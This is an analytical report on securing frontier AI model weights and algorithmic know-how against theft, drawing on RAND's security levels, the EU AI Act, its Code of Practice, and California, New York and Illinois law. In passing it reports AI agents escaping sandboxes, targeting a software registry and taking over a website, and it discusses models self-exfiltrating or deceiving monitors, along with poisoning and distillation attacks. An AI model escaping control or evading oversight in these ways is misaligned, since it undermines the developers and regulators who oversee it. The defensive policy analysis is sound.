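| Class | People | Time | Budget | Head start | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Opportunistic hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
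| OC4 | 100, including spies and burglars as well as hackers | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades | Top priorities of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so the same organisation can appear in several of them. RAND estimates that the leading countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them.

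Insiders belong to OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal gang, though the measures only partly overlap. The Discord group that used Mythos had amateur methods, but it got in with a contractor's help, so it counts as OC3.

### The 38 routes

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about (a zero-day) |
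| Using someone's credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a backdoor in a login product |
| Going around that system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from hardware |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in an office |
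| Suppliers | 3 | Getting in through a vendor |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Bribery, or placing a spy as a job candidate |

RAND found real attacks that used the vast majority of these routes, though mostly against targets other than AI companies. Some routes are cheap to exploit. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Many of the routes work independently, so strong protection against one does little to block the rest. If each of the nine categories gave attackers an independent 5% chance (an invented figure) of getting a model's parameters in a given year, the overall chance would be 37%. Blocking every route in one category would reduce it only to 34%.

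### What each level requires

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Typical additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multi-factor login, limited permissions, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Most of OC2 | Parameters only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | OC3 | Access only through software that hinders copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
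| SL4 | Most of OC4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of parameters during use, a ban on unauthorised devices, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly most of OC5 | An isolated network for all copies not serving customers, mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed, eight independent layers |

RAND's approach changes most at SL4, where it no longer trusts software or ordinary hardware at the most critical points. One of SL4's main requirements is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a chip's memory while the chip processes it. In mid-2024 RAND judged this feasible in the near term but not yet ready for everyday use.

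RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible", and achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at those levels can "likely" thwart the attackers they are meant to stop, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim would thwart most of its attackers.

### One stolen password at each level

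Suppose an attacker tricks a researcher into giving away a password. At SL1, the login system also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the researcher's phone. This stops many amateurs, but an attacker who can get the password this way can often get the code too.

At SL2 the researcher needs a physical security key for sensitive work, and the key won't work on a fake login page. The company also logs every sensitive action. The parameters are stored only on servers, so the attacker won't find them on the researcher's laptop.

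For SL3, RAND advises companies to assume that the attacker will get in anyway, or is the researcher. The researcher's account therefore only gives access to a program for working with the model, which doesn't let people freely copy its files. Other people must approve sensitive actions, and automatic monitoring checks for unusual behaviour. The company also gives fewer people access, so attackers have fewer people to trick.

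An SL4 developer continually checks for intruders on every device with access, and holds some actions for review before they take effect. If the attacker gets past these checks, the hardware limit still slows the transfer. At SL5, parameters outside the systems that serve customers are on a separate network, so the attacker can't use the password to reach them over the internet. Anyone who works on that network is supervised. The company also has no procedure for recovering a lost encryption key, since an attacker could use that procedure to steal one.

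### How the estimates came about

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. It then asked experts to help score each attack route for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score roughly estimates how likely one operation is to complete that step of an attack against an average technology company with SL1 security. RAND placed each defence in the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1.

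Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, so they are neither averages nor measured rates. Each score covers only one step of an attack. It does not give the chance that a whole theft would succeed, or that anyone would attempt it.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about state attackers, especially about signals leaking from hardware and access to large numbers of zero-days. RAND thinks its scores may be too low, because many state operations stay secret for years and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them with little extra effort.

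Experts disagreed even more widely about defences. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the parameters to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

The scale also predates AI models that can find many software flaws. RAND required four layers of security at SL4 mainly because states may hold many zero-days. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. A criminal gang may therefore have an ability that RAND associated with states. If so, a developer that meets the 2024 description of SL3 is less safe from such gangs than RAND intended.

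### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

A thief who can't get a model might steal the methods for making one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's scale to these methods. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, such as a better way to train a model or a cheaper way to run one. The paper draws on input from 20 experts, gathered mainly at a workshop in May 2025.

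Their list has 44 routes in the same nine categories. Six are specific to know-how: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, learning them from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later reveals them. (The other 38 are not quite the original 38. Distillation, for example, is gone, and seduction is new.)

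A developer can keep parameters on a few servers and monitor every connection to them, but know-how is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and researchers need to share it to do their jobs. It can also be small enough to fit within any practical upload limit. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

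The experts considered some routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed logins, badly configured systems and former employees. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that in October 2026, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its workplace messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. Intruders would be unlikely to find a model's parameters in a messaging service, but very likely to find staff discussions of how they trained it.

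The first two of the five levels for know-how are mostly ordinary good practice. At the third, a company divides its secrets into compartments and gives each person access only to the ones they need. This makes research harder, because many advances come from combining ideas from different teams. The fourth adds travel rules, a duty to report relationships, and compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in may notice something odd. The fifth bans remote work on the most sensitive secrets and adds on-site living quarters. Experts with a background in intelligence mostly considered the advanced physical measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

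### What stolen know-how lets an attacker build

A thief who steals a model's parameters has one working model immediately. Stolen know-how doesn't include a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Those new models would have only the safeguards the thief chose to add.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 that found better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years ahead needs an eighth as much computing as its rival for the same performance. A rival that stole those methods would remove that advantage. The methods could be worth more than any single model to a country short of advanced chips.

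The thief still needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use the methods. A stolen idea may also lose its value within weeks if others discover it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to estimate what particular secrets are worth, or how often rivals find them on their own.

A discovery made by an AI model can be as compact as a training method. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Someone who stole such a discovery could use it without the model that made it. The discovery might also weaken the encryption that protects model parameters, depending on which systems it breaks.

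### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the results. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need to defend against a state like China.

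Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal, who also wrote that Reuters could not verify the report. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can find some weaknesses but can't easily tell whether internal controls work. RAND also never intended its lists of measures as a formal standard, and its experts disagreed about whether the SL3 list was slightly too strict or too lenient. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 therefore means little.

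More importantly, nobody in this dispute claims the companies have reached SL4. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its security as insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic also said that no leading developer met that bar, though it is poorly placed to judge its competitors' security.

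Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI set different security targets in their 2025 safety frameworks, none of which promised SL5. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed security controls for models with "High" capabilities without naming a RAND level. For "Critical" capabilities, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI has overhauled its safety rules since its agents' intrusions in July 2026. xAI's target was to stop motivated thieves who don't work for a state, which is close to SL3.

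Outsiders have confirmed little about how well any of these commitments work, and a developer's own assessment can miss a whole system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a correction to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The company raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at the time from "very low" to "low".

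The article also contains what is probably Anthropic's account of the Discord group's use of Mythos. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that several workers at its data-labelling suppliers had used a security flaw to obtain an API key. They used the key to run models for purposes unrelated to their jobs. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos without filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

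If this is the same incident, the users had a less protected version of Mythos and had more than an ordinary login and a lucky guess. RAND's description of SL3 includes making suppliers' security as strong as the developer's own, and Anthropic's vendors fell short of that in April.

### Spies and insiders

No theft of a leading closed model's parameters is publicly known, and the espionage cases that came to light in late 2026 involve know-how and people.

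At least one person has been convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had taken confidential files about Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them. Because Ding had legitimate access, this required no sophisticated hacking. Prosecutors said Ding copied text into a notes app on a work laptop, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

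In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a listening device in a company conference room. Ma (2026) reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that the Justice Department alleged the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls would not have stopped a hidden microphone from recording a meeting, so companies also have to search their rooms for listening devices.

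RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" defines five security levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop from stealing its model weights. A developer at the first level (SL1) can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professional hackers making opportunistic attacks. SL3 protects against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 against standard operations by leading state hacking groups. SL5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

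AI companies have responded by hiring former intelligence officers. Ma gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Anthropic's hires over the three years come to 56, while RAND assumes that a single OC4 operation involves about 100 people. (Anthropic has other security staff, but a state can also run many operations at once.)

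The companies are also changing their offices, as Constantin (2026) described in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off some areas. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. These restricted areas are early versions of the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend. Anthropic wrote in a filing before its stock market listing that people with false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that states might pressure staff after they join. The hiring and office changes show that the companies take espionage seriously, but they are little evidence of whether the companies could stop it.

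### Whether SL5 is attainable and worth the cost

Some people want developers to reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. If a model could do the work of a research team, whoever stole it could use it to develop the next model. Anthropic's chief executive raised a related concern in *Our position on open-weights models*, writing that the main danger is authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the US has (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to start on SL5 before automation arrives, because RAND expects some of the work to take years.

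Progress is unlikely to come from the companies alone, because security is expensive and the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Neuberger is among the experts RAND thanked for contributing to its 2024 report. Rosen wants the government to give AI companies specialist help and classified information about threats.

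Others doubt that anyone can keep a file in constant use from being stolen by the most capable states. RAND's description of SL5 partly supports them, because it isolates the parameters completely "except for production use", and a commercial developer uses them in production all day on machines that answer requests from the internet. To protect these copies, RAND recommended developing special hardware that did not exist in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out more detailed requirements, but a written standard doesn't show that a working data centre can meet them.

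Supporters of SL5 can reply that a developer could keep its most capable model off the internet and sell access to a weaker one. Only the company's researchers would use the stronger model, and they would need to send out far less data than millions of customers would, so strict upload limits would be easier to set. The company would lose revenue, and its researchers would have to work in guarded rooms and would still know how they had built the model.

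Reaching SL4 would also improve security, even without full SL5. Leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones, so a state would have to make stealing from an SL4 developer one of its top priorities. A leading state might well do that for a leading AI model, but SL4 would be a greater obstacle to other states and to the theft of less important models.

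A third group thinks that secrecy buys little when open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Lambert's argument that a leak of Mythos in April 2026 would have done little harm points the same way. On this view, a state would be spending heavily to get something slightly better than what it could soon download for free. RAND's upper budget for an OC5 operation is $1 billion, more than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop from scratch. (A state that reuses existing tools and spies would pay much less than that.)

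Strong security could eliminate the lead it protects. If it slowed a developer's research by a hypothetical 10%, the developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year against a rival that did not slow down, and a four-month lead would be gone in just over three years.

That is a good argument against requiring SL5 for every model, but it is weaker for models that could automate research. If such a model made research ten times faster, four months of work would produce as much progress as 40 months do now. A developer of open models would fall far behind unless its own research sped up at about the same time. Open models are also easier to compare with the closed models that companies release than with those they keep for themselves, which may be further ahead and are the most worth stealing.

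The third group can answer that open models have kept up so far, and that their developers will also have AI researchers. Nobody can test this yet, but work on security that takes years to build has to start before anyone knows whether the third group is right. The two leading American companies have reportedly not yet completed SL3. Much of SL3 would be worth having even if the third group is right, including stricter vendor access, fewer people with access to the parameters and approval by several people.

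## What EU and US law requires against theft and tampering

RAND's security levels are recommendations that developers can ignore. The EU's AI Act makes cybersecurity a legal duty for developers of the most capable models, and some US states require large developers to describe how they protect their models' parameters. The laws differ most over whether a developer must report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

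### The duty in the AI Act

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

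The Article does not define "adequate". Recital 115 gives some guidance, though recitals only help courts interpret a law and do not create duties. It suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", so it covers stolen know-how and poisoned data as well as copied weights. It recommends security policies and access controls "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", a standard that very different levels of security could meet.

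Most leading developers use the *Code of Practice* to work out what the Act requires. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also lists Amazon and Mistral as signatories. Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre.

Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but regulators will assume a provider complies only if it follows formal European standards. The Code also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET therefore overstated the benefit of signing the Code when it wrote that doing so brings a "presumption of conformity".

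### Which attackers the Code covers

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice*, finalised in July 2025, requires signatories to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. Each signatory sets a Security Goal that states which attackers its protections should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors".

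The Code describes the first group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Apart from the currency, this description almost exactly matches RAND's class OC3. RAND also includes insiders in OC3, while the Code lists insider threats separately and defines them more broadly, to include accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves out. The attackers the Code names therefore correspond roughly to SL3, the level that OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reached or just missed in December 2026.

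The Code doesn't name state hackers, so its security goal covers them only if a provider regards them as "other expected threat actors". The drafters may not have wanted to demand protection that no company could yet provide. Still, given how many operations RAND thinks leading states can mount, the developer of a leading model could hardly claim not to expect state hackers. The Code also tells providers to consider their models' current and future capabilities when they set the goal.

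Each provider writes its own Security Goal, and the public may never see it in full. CSET criticised the safety chapter for letting providers decide how much risk is acceptable and for requiring them to publish only summaries, and only in some cases. Providers must give the full version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a Model Report that states the Security Goal and explains how far their measures follow guidance such as RAND's.

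### What the Code asks developers to do

Appendix 4 of the Code lists the measures. The main ones beyond ordinary office security are:

| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Keeping track of copies | An internal register of every device and place that stores parameters; alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Encryption | At least 256-bit encryption in storage and transit; decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing "as appropriate" |
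| Limiting interfaces | Access only for approved people and software, checked at least every six months; security reviews of the software; limits on the rate of output |
| Insiders | Background checks on staff and contractors; training to recognise threats; few people with direct access |
| Self-exfiltration | Sandboxes around models |
| Sabotage | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |
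| Testing the defences | Outside security reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, integrity tests of staff |

A provider can replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same purpose, if it explains why in the Model Report. It can also phase them in as its models become more capable.

The list goes further than SL3 in places. For example, it includes confidential computing, which is one of RAND's requirements for SL4, though the phrase "as appropriate" leaves room to postpone it. Measures that are in place can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026.

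The list covers tampering much less thoroughly. Commitment 6 does not mention altering a model, and checking the training data is the only measure aimed specifically at sabotage. Such a check could easily miss 250 poisoned documents among 155 million. The Code has no measure for signing model files or having a second person approve changes to a system prompt, so a company could adopt every measure in the table and still suffer an incident like the one at xAI. The list also barely covers distillation, although limits on output might slow it.

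Appendix 1 of the Code also treats "vulnerability to model exfiltration" as a source of systemic risk, so a provider must consider it when deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, and must leave a safety margin in case its protections fail. If the risk is too high, the provider may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk. On paper, then, a model that reliably refuses harmful requests could still fail the assessment because it is too easy to steal.

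### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free, so the provider should spend its money elsewhere. The earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, supports this reasoning.

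Comparing the models is difficult because a closed model could be worse than an open one overall but better at something dangerous. For example, a weaker closed model might contain more knowledge about pathogens than gpt-oss, whose biology data OpenAI had cut. The Code's test for whether a new model is as safe as an older one uses both general benchmarks and benchmarks for the specific risk, but the Code sets no such test for the security exemption.

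The exemption is also too broad because it removes the whole commitment, not only the protection against theft. A free alternative makes a stolen copy less valuable, but it does not protect customers if someone tampers with the model they use. A backdoor in a closed model would harm a bank that uses the model to write software, even if a better open model existed.

This could affect many models. If open models stay about four months behind, a closed model will become exempt roughly four months after its release, though customers may keep using it for much longer. Article 55(1)(d) has no similar exemption, so the provider would still have to provide "adequate" protection under the Act but could no longer rely on the Code to know what that meant.

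### When protection ends

Signatories must protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Guarding the parameters from theft after that would serve no purpose, because they would either no longer exist or be free for anyone to download.

A developer that publishes a model still has other obligations under the Code. Its safety mitigations must suit the way it releases the model and withstand attempts to remove them through further training. The second requirement is demanding, because people have cheaply removed refusals from open models.

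Tampering remains a concern after a model is published, because the company often continues to run it for customers, who need to know that they are using the approved version. Ending the duty on deletion raises a more practical problem, because the provider must have found every copy, including backups, which it can confirm only with a reliable register of copies.

### What a provider must report

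The EU AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An undetected theft of model parameters might cause none of these harms for months.

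The Code is clearer. It sets a deadline for the first report, which depends on what happened:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights";
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The time runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The Code defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of the parameters from secure storage by the model itself or by anyone unauthorised. A theft is therefore reportable even if nobody has used the stolen copy. (The wording is a little awkward, since the deadlines apply when the model's involvement "led to" the breach. In an ordinary theft the model is the loot, not the cause.)

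However, the European Commission says that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that the law doesn't require it to report a theft until somebody suffers one of the listed harms.

The Commission has tried to make it easier to report serious incidents. In November 2025 it published a reporting template, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

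Companies may still report very little. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but had filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board.

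Euractiv concluded that OpenAI might be reading "serious" rather narrowly, and the EU AI Act leaves room for that reading. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, as planned. General-purpose models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

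The AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. Before these powers took effect, the European Commission said it would continue to prefer technical talks with providers and use the powers where talks were not enough.

The Commission soon used the mildest of these powers. By 9 October it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks that summer, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews article. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described the Commission's questions in November. It asked how many incidents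 there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would publicly confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So four months after its powers began, the Commission had not opened a formal case or fined anyone over these incidents.

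Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, and both companies' models were being tested when they escaped. The exclusion is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was already selling it. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

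The same question matters for theft, because a developer's newest model is usually the most worth stealing and may spend months in internal use before release. Recital 115 refers to the "entire model lifecycle" and the Code requires signatories to protect unreleased parameters, which suggests that the duty begins before release. But neither a recital nor a voluntary code can override an exclusion in the Act. If the Commission opens a case, its decision may show how far the security duty applies to unreleased models.

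In an open letter that Uuk summarised, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers called on the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### California, New York and Illinois

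In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them in January 2026, when its law SB 53 took effect.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased parameters from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law addresses tampering more explicitly than the EU's Code does, but it sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak protection.

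California's reporting duty is much narrower. Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their modification or exfiltration, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer does not have to tell California about a theft that causes neither. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

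An incident is reportable before anyone is hurt if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This might cover a model that tricked its monitors in order to copy its own files out, but it would not cover a human who stole the same files.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, reports that the act gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered the theft of parameters if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. Later amendments largely replaced the bill's definition of an incident with California's. Developers therefore have less time to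 report in New York than in California, but must report much the same narrow set of events.

| | EU Code | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft reportable before anyone is hurt | Yes | No | No |
| Time for the first report of a theft | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of yearly turnover, under the Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

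For a company with $500 million in revenue, 3% is $15 million. The difference between EU and state fines is even greater for larger companies.

Early reporting is most useful for thefts, because it gives governments and likely victims time to respond before the thief acts. Requiring reports only after harm occurs would spare regulators some trivial reports, and would give spies less to steal from the government office that collects details of companies' security failures. But a duty limited to complete or probable theft of parameters would produce few reports anyway, since nobody has publicly confirmed any such theft from a leading developer.

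Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could notice poor protection before a theft, whereas incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. How much auditors find will depend on whether they test a company's defences or only read its policies.

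The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which could cover access to model parameters, are due by 31 January 2027. Because the accord is voluntary, it cannot by itself oblige a company to report a theft.

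### A hypothetical theft

Suppose a company that has signed the EU's Code sells access to a closed model with strong hacking abilities. On Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that a backup server has been sending data to an unknown address for three weeks. The register of copies shows that the server held the model customers use and a test version that does not refuse requests. Nobody knows yet whether the thief got complete files.

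The company already has reason to suspect exfiltration, so it can't wait for certainty before reporting. Its first report is due by Saturday 6 March. It must give the dates, the chain of events, the model involved, any known harm and victims, what the company is doing in response, and what it recommends the authorities do. It must also record anything it doesn't know. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by 3 April. A final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days of the incident being "resolved".

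It is hard to tell when a theft would count as resolved. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has repaired the harm "if possible" and has assessed and reduced the systemic risks. The company can close the route the thief used, but it can't retrieve the files. It might reasonably call the incident resolved in May, while the thief is still learning to use the model.

The company also has to revise its Model Report, because the theft undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. The Code gives it "a reasonable amount of time" to finish, with no fixed deadline. The company can build on its existing report, which should compare the model's risks with mitigations in place to its risks at full ability. The second assessment is now the relevant one for the stolen copy.

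In the earlier example with invented numbers, expected harm was 6 when the chance of theft was 5%. If theft is certain, expected harm rises to 1 + 100 = 101. Under the Code, a provider whose risk has become unacceptable should take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Withdrawing it would remove only the 1 unit of harm that doesn't depend on theft, and would take the model away from defenders who use it to find flaws. Warning the owners of vulnerable software would probably do more good, and the company can recommend this in the first report.

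Suppose the thief posts the customer version online on 20 March. The Code does not specify that the provider must be the one to publish the parameters. Read literally, it would release the company from Commitment 6 for that version the same day, and would also exempt every weaker closed model. The parameters would no longer be secret, but the company would still be serving the model to customers, and the intruder who had reached the backup server might still be able to alter it.
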